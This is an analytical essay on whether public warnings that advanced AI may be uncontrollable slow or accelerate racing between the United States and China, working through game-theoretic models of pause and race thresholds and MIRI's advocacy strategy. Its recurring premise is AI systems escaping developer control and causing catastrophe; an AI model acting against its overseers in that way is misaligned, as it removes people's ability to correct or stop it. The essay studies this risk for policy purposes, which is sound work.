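# Does publicizing the difficulty of controlling AI slow or speed up racing between states?

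## The question and the ideas it rests on

Researchers, heads of AI companies and some governments have said publicly that advanced AI may be hard or impossible to control. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. The people who issue these warnings mostly want everyone to be more careful. It is much less clear how the warnings affect states, especially the United States and China, which compete to lead in AI.

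A warning here means any public statement, with or without evidence, that advanced AI is or will be hard to control. Some people expect a government that believes a warning to hold back, since no government wants to build something it cannot stop. Others expect it to notice mainly that someone is about to build something extremely powerful, and to hurry to build it before a rival does.

One simple argument for restraint is that people avoid what they know is bad for them. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that the whole world coordinates on eating hardly any sand, without a treaty, because people know that eating it does them no good. If uncontrolled AI would be as bad for whoever built it, spreading good information might be most of what is needed to stop people from building it. Grace also reports a reply from friends who accept the danger. They argue that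 racing is worth it as long as there is a small hope of surviving, your side would use the power somewhat better, and the other side will build it anyway.

### Who has acted on these views

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the clearest example of a group betting that publicity will lead to restraint. It worked on the technical side of the problem for most of its history, but in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* it announced that policy and communications would probably rank above research from then on. MIRI (2024) then published a communications strategy that aims to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) worldwide. MIRI's staff think legislators will pass strong enough laws if and only if they understand that misaligned smarter-than-human systems would kill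 everyone, "including their children". Otherwise, they expect normal political bargaining to reduce such laws to compromises, which they don't believe would be enough. Several people had advised them to be more diplomatic and to save up credibility, but they decided against it, partly because many other organisations were already taking that approach. In the meantime they ask for an "off-switch", meaning international controls on computing power that would let governments halt dangerous development if they later decide to.

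The strategy's main audience is policymakers and their staff, followed by policy advisers and then the general public. MIRI particularly wants to reach advisers with national security experience, because it hopes they can think carefully about risk. That is reasonable, but their job also includes asking what a rival could do with a new technology, so a warning might well be most likely to backfire with them.

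MIRI has kept to this course. In September 2025, its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, under the heading *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, they reject talking about job losses or bioterrorism instead, arguing that people notice when someone is manipulating them. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, reported that a congressman had held the book up in the chambers of Congress. Outside MIRI, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, called on governments to act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot".

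Yet MIRI has also withheld information for fear of speeding up AI progress. A staff member, commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, recalled that the institute had made its research "closed-by-default" years earlier for this reason. That fear concerned technical results, which help people build things directly. A warning doesn't explain how to build anything, but it can still show people that there is something worth building.

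The critics of MIRI's strategy have mostly had other complaints. The alignment researcher Seth Herd objects in *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* that experts who publicly contradict each other about the danger give everyone else an excuse to ignore all of them. Herd also sees almost no chance of humanity "relinquishing the prize of strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can). When MIRI launched an advertising campaign in November 2026, rcc (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, complained in *rcc's Shortform* that the film neither defined superintelligence nor explained why it would lead to extinction. rcc also guessed that many viewers would confuse it with President Trump's new name for AI, "Super Intelligence". This complaint matters because an audience may take a different message from a warning than its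 author intended.

### Alignment, loss of control and superintelligence

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. This is difficult because developers create a modern system by adjusting an enormous number of numerical connections until it performs well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. They have only a limited understanding of the result. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can correct or stop them any more. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant domains.

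Herd reduces MIRI's argument to three steps. People will develop better-than-human AI that pursues goals autonomously, those goals won't match human goals closely enough, and the result will be some kind of doom. The argument does not depend on how fast this happens or by what means. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the MIRI authors' book, finds the case far from settled. Expert estimates of the danger vary so widely that a government can find support for nearly any number. Herd puts the estimates of MIRI's leaders above 90%, while Grace, writing in 2022, gave the median machine learning researcher's figure for human extinction as 5 to 10%. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) notes that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has called 10% within twenty years a reasonable number but has also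 said that the risk is really more than 50%.

Herd also argues that the developers of the first very capable systems will probably want them to follow instructions, and won't try to build in the values of all humanity. That makes alignment easier. But solving alignment would only remove the loss of control. The rivalry would remain, because an aligned superintelligence would serve its makers, which makes it so valuable to build one first.

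### What a race between states is

A race is a competition in which each state gives up some safety or restraint to reach advanced AI before its rival. Not all competition counts as a race, because two countries could both spend heavily on AI without skipping any safety tests.

Companies also race and cut corners for similar reasons, but they are subject to a government. If two American companies both want to slow down but are afraid to do it alone, a law can require both to do so at the same time. Nobody can pass such a law for the United States and China. A company that comes second also loses only customers and perhaps investors, while a government that comes second may fear for its country's security.

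Some writers doubt that "race" is the right word. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, ask how real the race is, and Grace suspects that the idea of a race persists even where the incentives don't support it. Game theory helps show what incentives would make it a race.

A player's best response is the choice that gives them the most, given what the other player does. In Grace's model of an arms race, two states, A and B, can each race or pause (Grace calls these "build" and "pass"). Each owns ten units of wealth, racing costs one unit, and a state that races while the other pauses takes everything the other has. Grace then changes the model so that if either state races, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose their ten units. The table gives the average result for A and then for B.

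| What A and B do | No risk of disaster | 50% risk if anyone races |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A races, B pauses | 9, −10 | −1, −10 |
| A pauses, B races | −10, 9 | −10, −1 |
| Both race | −1, −1 | −6, −6 |

Without the risk of disaster, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B pauses (9 instead of 0) or races (−1 instead of −10), and the same is true for B. So both race, and both end up worse off than if both had paused.

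Once the risk is included, A should pause if B pauses, because racing alone means spending one unit for an even chance of gaining or losing ten, an average of −1. If B races, A should race too, because racing averages −6 and pausing gives −10. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt or an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if, and only if, it expects the other to do so. Mutual pause and mutual racing are both stable, and the states' expectations of each other decide which one they get. On these numbers, A should pause only if it thinks B is more than 80% likely to pause. Grace made the numbers up, and how dangerous racing must be for the game to become a trust dilemma depends on them.

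In these terms, MIRI hopes that a warning will move both states out of the prisoner's dilemma. But a state that fully believes the warning can still race if it expects its rival to. That may be why MIRI's work covers more than the danger. A memo on the list of MIRI's updates, revised in October 2026, collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures that point to a willingness to cooperate. Analysts who spoke to CBS News for *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* likewise treated distrust as the problem to overcome.

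Distrust can also grow without bad intentions on either side. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Suppose the United States builds a huge data centre to study how to control advanced AI. Officials in Beijing can see the data centre but can't tell what it is for, so they build one too. Both governments now have reason to expect a race that neither wanted.

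### Five claims in one warning

Warnings that AI will be hard to control usually also include claims about how powerful it could become. In *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues argue that the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like today's methods is human extinction. They also define superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones, and say they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. They wrote this to bring about a halt, but a defence ministry could read it as a list of capabilities to acquire.

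A warning can contain up to five claims, and a self-interested government has a different reason to respond to each, so it helps to consider them separately.

The belief that racing is dangerous should make a government hold back, because racing is worth less if even the winner may lose control of AI along with everybody else.

*The technology is powerful.* This should make a government hurry, because it raises both the gain from coming first and the loss from coming second. Officials often recognize the power and the danger at the same time. The website of the MIRI authors' book, answering the question *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, quotes one official who mentions that AI might take over the human race and immediately adds, "It's really powerful stuff, AI."

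*Superintelligence is near.* Taken alone, this should make a government hurry, because a state that starts late has less time to catch up. But for a government that already fears losing control, it makes an agreement more urgent. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects superintelligence around early 2028 if nobody intervenes, and concludes that avoiding catastrophe may well require a pause or a drastic slowdown within six to twelve months. A government worried mostly about its rival could respond to the same forecast by doubling its AI budget.

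*A particular state is ahead.* This should make the state behind hurry, while the leader can give up some of its lead to work on safety, if it isn't too afraid of being overtaken. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", as Liu and Widder recount. Sputnik was the Soviet satellite launched in 1957, which Americans took as proof that they had fallen behind.

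*More time may or may not be enough to solve the problem.* If it isn't, no lead is worth having and a government should hold back. If it is, a government should want time, which it could get from a joint pause or from a lead large enough to let it stop and work only on safety. Much of the disagreement about warnings comes down to the choice between a pause and a lead. MIRI's position is that humanity should build smarter-than-human systems someday, but only once it knows how to do so safely. A government that trusts only itself to use the time well could agree with this and conclude that it needs a bigger lead.

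### What slowing down can mean

In the payoff table, a state either races or pauses, but real governments have more options. "Slowing" or "speeding up" a race can refer to changes in at least three things: how much a state invests in advanced AI (in money, chips and people), how much safety it gives up to develop it sooner, and how willing it is to make an agreement with its rival.

Grace draws a similar distinction among ways of slowing down AI. One can reduce the overall pace of progress, shift effort from riskier work to other work, or halt certain kinds of systems until there is strong confidence that they are safe. Only a reduction in the overall pace would necessarily be visible in a budget.

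The measures can easily move in different directions. A frightened government might double its spending and put much of the increase into testing, so that it arrives sooner and gives up less safety. Or it might open talks while trying to stay ahead. In September 2026 President Trump, asked whether the industry should slow down, answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to Chen (2026) in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that the two governments began a dialogue on AI that same month. An observer could conclude that the warnings had failed or that they were working, depending on whether they looked only at the president's answer or only at the talks.

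## When belief in the danger makes a pause rational

Grace's made-up numbers don't establish how bad a disaster has to be before a pause makes sense. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question with a model of two states that care only about their own interests. In the model, each state will keep to a joint pause if it fears loss of control enough, and with even greater fear it will pause while its rival races. This is the strongest formal case that warnings slow racing, provided that warnings make states more afraid.

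Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. They have a stake in the answer, but their final formulas follow from their assumptions, and anyone can check the algebra.

### How the model works

Each state either races or pauses. Pausing means holding off development to make the system as safe as possible, and a state that pauses can still get to superintelligence first. Five quantities decide what each state can expect:

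- The capability gap, Δ, is how far one state is ahead in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 when they are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the loser gets nothing, and at 0 it ends up as well off as the winner.
- The cost of lost control, C, compares loss of control with a safe win, which counts as 1. It can be much larger than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ (sigma), is low when a small advantage nearly settles who wins and high when luck matters more.
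- Safety, s, is the chance that the winner's system stays under control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so a racing winner loses control 15% of the time.

Loss of control costs both states C, whichever of them caused it. State A's average payoff is therefore:

(chance A wins) × [s of A − (1 − s of A) × C] + (chance B wins) × [s of B × (1 − W) − (1 − s of B) × C]

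Let P be A's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If A is ahead, P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when the states are equal. If A races while its rival pauses, it gets a boost, b = (1 − s) / σ, and its chance rises to P / (P + (1 − P) × e^(−b)). With σ at 0.1, b is 1.5, and a state that races alone against an equal wins about 82% of the time.

### Two equal rivals

Suppose two equal states compete for a prize, the loser gets nothing (W = 1), and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so each can expect 0.5. If A races while B pauses, A can expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or about 0.695 − 0.1226C. This is more than 0.5 only while C is below about 1.6, which is A's joint-pause threshold. Above that threshold, A does better by pausing as long as B pauses too.

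If B races, A can expect 0.425 − 0.15C from racing and 0.182 − 0.1226C from pausing. Pausing is now better only when C is above about 8.9, A's solo-pause threshold. This threshold is so much higher because B still wins 82% of the time when A pauses alone, so A gives up most of its chance of winning to reduce the chance of disaster only from 15% to about 12%.

The same comparisons give the general formulas, in which P is again the state's own chance of winning when both do the same:

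Joint-pause threshold: C = W / (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−b)) × (1 − P) − 1

Solo-pause threshold: C = sW / (1 − s) × (e^b − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

The table gives A's average payoff at three levels of C.

| What A and B do | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A races, B pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| A pauses, B races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

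The states are in a prisoner's dilemma at C = 1 and a trust dilemma at C = 5. At C = 10, each should pause whatever the other does.

Between the thresholds, more fear also reduces how confident a state must be that the other will pause. At C = 2, A should pause only if it thinks B is at least 79% likely to pause, but at C = 5 a 20% chance is enough. So a warning that both governments believe could make a pause much easier to reach, even if it moves neither past a threshold.

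With W at 1, a safe defeat scores 0, so C = 8.9 means that losing control is about nine times as far below defeat as victory is above it. Someone who takes loss of control to mean that everyone dies could easily set C higher. Yet neither the United States nor China has stopped. Either their governments doubt that racing carries anything like a 15% risk, or they imagine something much milder than extinction, or they don't decide the way the model's states do. *The Selfish Moratorium* (2026), the modelers' own account from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more from racing than they risk.

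### When one state is ahead

Both formulas contain 1 − P, a state's chance of losing an even contest, so the thresholds are lower for the state ahead and higher for the state behind. Roussel and colleagues name four possible outcomes. In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust, the trust dilemma, they could both pause or both race. In Subversion the state ahead pauses and the state behind races.

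Subversion requires one side to be ahead, but not by an enormous margin. Suppose A is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time if both make the same choice (Δ = 0.2, with the other values as before). Both race if C is below about 1.4, and both pause if it is above about 3.6. Between those values, A pauses and B races, because B would probably lose if it paused too but has a decent chance of overtaking a rival that has stopped. A's chance of winning then drops from 88% to 62%.

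A warning that raised C from 1 to 3 for both governments would therefore stop only the leading one. The chance of disaster would still fall from 15% to under 6%, but the leading government would give up its lead in exchange, and its advisers would surely point this out.

### A smaller prize and a surer technology

Reducing the winner's advantage makes pausing easier. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning (W = 0.7), the thresholds for equal rivals fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Promises to share the benefits would have this effect if a rival believed them. A warning that emphasizes how powerful superintelligence would be has the opposite effect. It may also lower C, because C is a ratio. If the prize doubles in value and the disaster looks no worse than before, C halves.

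Technological uncertainty matters even more. With σ at 0.2 and W back at 1, a state that races alone wins only 68% of the time, and the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible and conclude that certainty encourages racing. This counts against publicity, because a warning that loss of control is coming also implies that superintelligence can be built. If a warning raises C from 1 to 1.5 but lowers σ from 0.2 to 0.1, the two states move from a trust dilemma to a prisoner's dilemma, even though both now fear loss of control more.

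However, their interpretation of σ doesn't quite fit their formulas. The two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, even when both pause, so somebody always gets superintelligence in this model. σ measures how reliably extra speed decides who that is. Doubt only about whether anyone can build it would shrink the stakes of every choice equally and leave both thresholds unchanged. (If racing itself were expensive, doubt would discourage it.) So the warnings to worry about are those that make the route look known, for example by claiming that today's methods will produce superintelligence with more computing power. A government that believes this has reason to think that whoever buys the most chips will win.

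### A worse disaster and a likelier one

People can warn that loss of control would be terrible, or that it is likely. In simpler models, both warnings discourage racing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, measures payoffs relative to a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. On that scale, a 10% risk of disaster is enough to make a joint pause stable if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad.

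In the model of Roussel and colleagues, raising C always favours pausing, but raising the probability of disaster does not always do so. If s for a racing state falls from 0.85 to 0.70, its risk of losing control doubles from 15% to 30%. The joint-pause threshold then falls from 1.6 to about 0.6, but the solo-pause threshold rises from 8.9 to about 21. A state with C at 10 would therefore pause alone when racing carries a 15% risk, but at 30% it races if its rival does.

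This happens because the boost from racing, b, depends on s. Doubling the risk also doubles b, and a state that races alone then wins 95% of the time, so pausing while a rival races hardly lowers the chance of disaster. If the risk doubles but b stays at 1.5, both thresholds fall, to about 0.3 and 3.1.

| Equal rivals | Joint-pause threshold | Solo-pause threshold |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
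| W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 30% risk, and racing is faster | 0.6 | 21 |
| 30% risk, and racing is no faster | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 10% risk, and racing is no slower | 2.9 | 15 |

For most warnings, the jump to 21 is an artefact of linking risk to speed. That link makes sense when a state chooses how many safety tests to skip, because skipping more of them lets it finish sooner. But a warning changes how dangerous governments think their current race is, without changing how many tests they skip or how fast their engineers work.

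The link does hold for one kind of warning, though. Some researchers say that making superintelligence safe will take many years of work. If so, a careful state has to fall much further behind a careless one than people had assumed, and a government that hears this learns both that racing is dangerous and that restraint would set it back further. This does make a solo pause harder to justify, as the model predicts.

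Warnings that control is impossible raise a different problem, because Roussel and colleagues assume that a pause removes all the risk. If a pause left a 5% risk, and racing gave the same boost as before, the thresholds for equal rivals would rise to about 2.7 and 14. If it left the full 15%, no value of C would make either state pause, because pausing would slow it down without reducing the risk. This assumes that somebody eventually builds superintelligence whether or not there is a pause. A government convinced that control is impossible would want a ban on anyone building it, which the model doesn't include as an option.

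### Whether a state would ever pause alone

Other models support the joint-pause threshold. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had already argued that the assumptions that make the United States want to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous, which leaves the two states in a trust dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

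Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give the simplest version in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. A country that stays careful while the other accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c. A country that accelerates against a careful rival gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) and loses c, so mutual care is stable when c is larger than that gain.

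The threshold for pausing alone is much less reliable. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries suffer the harm c as soon as either accelerates. A country whose rival has accelerated will suffer c whatever it does, so it should accelerate too, however large c is. The LessWrong essay reaches the same result whenever doom is less than certain.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, draws the most pessimistic conclusion from this. Tan considers two states that are already close to deploying artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy bears a fixed cost and takes most of the prize, but if the system turns out misaligned, both suffer the same disaster. Holding back doesn't reduce a state's risk, because its rival deploys instead. Suppose that deployment costs 1, the system is safe 85% of the time, the second state gets nothing, and a disaster costs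 each state 100. Each state will try to deploy first for any prize worth more than about 1.2, although deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is worth more than about 19. If a disaster costs 1,000, the second threshold rises to about 178, but the first stays at about 1.2. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

Roussel and colleagues get a different answer because a pausing state in their model still beats a racing rival 18% of the time, and wins safely when it does. If that chance were zero, C would cancel out of their formula as it does from Tan's. So the disagreement is about whether one state's restraint makes the world safer while the other keeps racing. It probably does years before the finish, when a leader that slows down still has a good chance of winning, but probably not in the last weeks of a close race. Tan makes a similar distinction,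 describing Abraham and colleagues' model as one of the choice made before the race begins. If this is right, a warning can do much more good before governments think they are near the end of the race than after.

Tan also says that the result fits what happened in 2024 and 2025, when the race accelerated while experts were warning of the danger. That is weak evidence, because governments that simply didn't believe the experts would have behaved the same way. The models have one remedy in common. Tan finds that sharing the prize can eliminate the suicide region, much as a lower W makes it easier to pause.

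Abraham and colleagues also model repeated choices, which lets them include what countries earn from AI before artificial general intelligence arrives. In each round it may or may not arrive, and until it does, the countries collect returns on ordinary progress. If accelerating raises those returns, c has to outweigh the increase as well. The extra returns count nine times over when there is a 90% chance in each round that artificial general intelligence doesn't arrive, and once when that chance is 50%. A warning that the technology is near can therefore make it easier to hold back, since countries have less left to earn before it arrives.

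### Is defeat as bad as catastrophe?

All of this assumes that a state can think loss of control worse than losing to its rival. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, assume that it can't. They study AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove to other countries how someone had used them, and ask whether two powers would keep an agreement that relied on such chips. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each power, and winning an unrestricted race is worth U. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. A power has no reason to cheat as long as

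U × (1 − probability of catastrophe) × (chance that the first to cheat wins) < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the probability of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement holds unless the cheater has at least a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think chips of this kind could expose cheating quickly enough to keep the cheater's chance below 74%.

This inequality has no term for the severity of the catastrophe. Extinction can't count as worse than defeat, so a warning can affect the decision only by making catastrophe seem more likely. The same is true of Roussel and colleagues' model if W is 1 and C is 0. For equal rivals, with a lone racer still winning 82% of the time, a joint pause is then stable only if racing carries a risk of catastrophe above 39%. The median expert's estimate is far below that. If C is 1.6, a 15% risk is enough.

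Suppose catastrophe were worse than defeat in Aarne and Petrie's example. If it scored below −3.5 instead of 0, neither power would cheat, even if the cheater were certain to win the race. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, but they expect that accounting for this preference would make cheating more tempting, especially when the risk is low. They would be right if accounting for it meant raising the score for defeat, because a cheater would then have less to lose. But a warning about loss of control makes cheating less tempting, because it lowers the score for catastrophe without raising the score for defeat.

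The effect of a warning about severity depends on how a government compares losing the race with losing control of AI. Leaders who expect a victorious rival to remove or kill them may see little difference between the two. Telling them that extinction would be very bad won't change much, though telling them that it is likely might. A government that thinks its country would survive coming second, perhaps poorer and less influential, has more reason to care how bad losing control would be. Strategists who describe second place as the end of the nation therefore weaken warnings about severity, whether or not they mean to.

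### Do the assumptions fit real governments?

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk on surveys of experts, mainly the one in Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In that survey, conducted in October 2023, researchers estimated the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10% and the mean 19%, so 15% is a reasonable middle value. But Roussel and colleagues justify it by the share of respondents, 38% to 51%, who saw at least a 10% chance of such outcomes, which measures how widespread the worry is rather than how large the risk is.

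The survey question also covered the future as a whole, including futures in which countries cooperate, but the model requires the risk when a racing state wins. Aarne and Petrie point out that this risk should be higher than the survey's overall figure.

A newer estimate is lower, though it concerns a different event. In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median estimate was 10% if AI progresses rapidly and 2% if slowly. At a 10% risk, with racing as fast as before, the thresholds for equal rivals rise to about 2.9 and 15.

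None of these figures is reliable. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked the question.

The cost of lost control, C, is an even bigger difficulty. The model treats it as fixed and the same for both states, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about it to future work. Yet they also say that states act on their perception of the cost. The model shows what states would do at each level of fear, but it can't show whether warnings raise that level in both capitals and by similar amounts.

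As evidence that the perceived cost is rising, the paper lists events mostly from 2023 and 2024. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain, President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, and eleven countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of safety institutes. These events show that governments took the subject seriously for a while, but a state can easily found an institute without slowing its AI development. The opinion polls cited in the paper are of Americans, and a person can worry about extinction because it seems likely, without having changed their mind about how bad it would be.

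Researchers didn't clearly become more worried in those years either. The share who saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, although the later survey drew on a wider group. The American public does seem uneasy. The LessWrong essay cites a February 2026 poll in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly.

The list also stops before the United States changed course. In September 2026 the Trump administration rejected a pause, arguing that China wouldn't pause, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That refusal is compatible with a low C, but in the base case with equal rivals, it would be rational at any C up to 8.9 for a government that expects its rival to race.

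## Why both governments must believe it, and believe each other

Roussel and colleagues assume that both states put the same cost, C, on losing control. A warning might convince only one government, but their formulas can also be applied to that case because they compare each state's options separately.

For the two equal rivals, the joint-pause threshold is 1.6 and the solo-pause threshold is 8.9. If A puts C at 10 and B puts it at 1, A will pause and B will race, regardless of what the other does. A's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 18%, while the risk of disaster falls only from 15% to about 12%. Even by A's own reckoning, its average payoff barely rises, from −1.08 to −1.04, while B's doubles from 0.28 to 0.57.

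If A puts C at 5, it doesn't pause at all. It would pause if B did, but it expects B to race, so it races too and the risk stays at 15%. To an outside observer, this looks the same as if neither government had believed the warning.

A warning adds little safety to an equal race if only one side hears it. When one state is well ahead, the effect depends on which side hears it. In the table, state A would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. A government that is afraid puts C at 5, and one that isn't puts it at 1.

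| Who is afraid | What they do | A's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both race | 88% | 15% |
| Only A, which is ahead | A pauses, B races | 62% | 6% |
| Only B, which is behind | Both pause, if they trust each other | 88% | 0% |

If B pauses, A has no reason to race, even though it isn't afraid. Racing would raise its chance of winning only from 88% to 97%, and 15% of the time it would lose control of what it had won. Only B stands to gain from cutting corners, so B most needs convincing. If the United States is ahead, it is A, which is a problem for campaigners who mostly reach people in Washington.

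### Would two frightened governments stop?

Katzke and Futerman think that two governments that understood the stakes would both prefer restraint. Their argument has five steps:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene, and it requires superintelligence to defeat nuclear deterrence.
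2. Governments know this, act rationally and care above all about their own survival, not about conquest.
3. A system that could defeat every army would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control of it.
4. A sudden jump leaves little time to work out how to control the system, and racing leaves even less.
5. Each government would therefore hold back if it expected the other to, which makes the race a trust dilemma.

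The first two steps come from people who want the United States to race, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Katzke and Futerman accept them only for the sake of argument. They claim only that loss of control is more likely and worse if superintelligence is as decisive as the advocates of racing believe, and take no position on how likely it is in general. They also argue that a rival might attack the project before it succeeded, and that the few people running it would gain enough power to end democracy at home.

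If this is right, a government that accepts the usual reason for racing has already accepted most of the reason for stopping, so a warning needs to add little. The two governments would also need little trust in each other. Suppose each gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone, roughly the kind of payoffs that Katzke and Futerman use as an illustration. Each should then hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the other will.

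They also describe a case in which a government knows about the danger and races anyway. In this case, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It goes ahead because going ahead seems less risky than stopping.

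A warning could change this decision by persuading the Americans either that their own risk is above 20% or that a Chinese project is less than 10% likely. If it convinced Beijing, and Washington knew it had, the Americans could come to think a Chinese project that unlikely without changing their minds about AI.

Abraham and colleagues, in their model for RAND, give a more conditional answer. They assume that one of the two countries will develop artificial general intelligence whatever happens, so being careful means developing it more slowly, not giving it up. They weigh the harm from accelerating against the gain from accelerating alone. A decisive military advantage would increase both, because it would make an accident worse, as Katzke and Futerman argue, but would also widen the gap between coming first and coming second.

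The disagreement is mostly about what happens if both sides hold back. In Katzke and Futerman's argument, nobody then builds superintelligence, so a state that only wants to survive gains little by breaking the agreement. The logic seems right to me, but it describes a ban rather than a slowdown. A government that thinks someone will build superintelligence sooner or later is closer to those in the RAND model, and it needs to be much more afraid before it will hold back. Campaigners therefore have to convince governments both that the technology is dangerous and that a ban is possible.

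### What changes when rivals can react

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries react to each other. In one version, both stay careful until one accelerates, then both accelerate for good, which game theorists call a grim trigger. A country that cheats gets a head start for only one round before both are in the same dangerous race.

Suppose a lasting head start is worth 30, and a country that accelerates also gains 1 more each round from ordinary progress in AI. The table shows how large the harm from accelerating must be for both countries to stay careful.

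| Chance in each round that artificial general intelligence arrives | Rival never reacts | Rival reacts after one round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39 | 12 |
| 50% | 31 | 16 |

Restraint is much easier in both rows when rivals can react to cheating. A short timeline makes restraint slightly easier if rivals never react, but harder if they do, because a government that cheats is more likely to finish before anyone can respond. A forecast that superintelligence is two years away is therefore more dangerous between governments that could otherwise have kept each other in check.

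Near-term profits also matter. Abraham and colleagues find that when artificial general intelligence is far off, long-term restraint is possible if careful development is more profitable in the meantime than mutual acceleration. If acceleration is more profitable, a frightening warning about the distant future may do little to slow it.

All of these versions assume that the two countries see the benefits and risks the same way. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that real governments may draw different conclusions from the same information. For instance, a country might think it could push more of the harm from an accident onto others.

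### When the security dilemma is mild

Some rivals find it much easier than others to hold back. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) begins with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each hunter would rather have a share of the stag than a rabbit, but one may still chase a rabbit because he fears that another hunter doesn't understand the situation, can't control himself, or distrusts a third.

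According to Jervis, states are more likely to cooperate when mutual cooperation benefits them more, mutual defection harms them more, they gain less by exploiting the other side, they lose less by being exploited, or each side has more reason to expect cooperation. If both governments believe a warning that AI is hard to control, mutual racing looks worse to them and racing alone looks less attractive. But Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited is the main driver of the security dilemma, and describing AI as a decisive weapon makes that fear worse.

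He illustrates this with the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought one would almost certainly mean catastrophe. The two sides could have agreed about how terrible the weapon was and still disagreed about whether to hurry.

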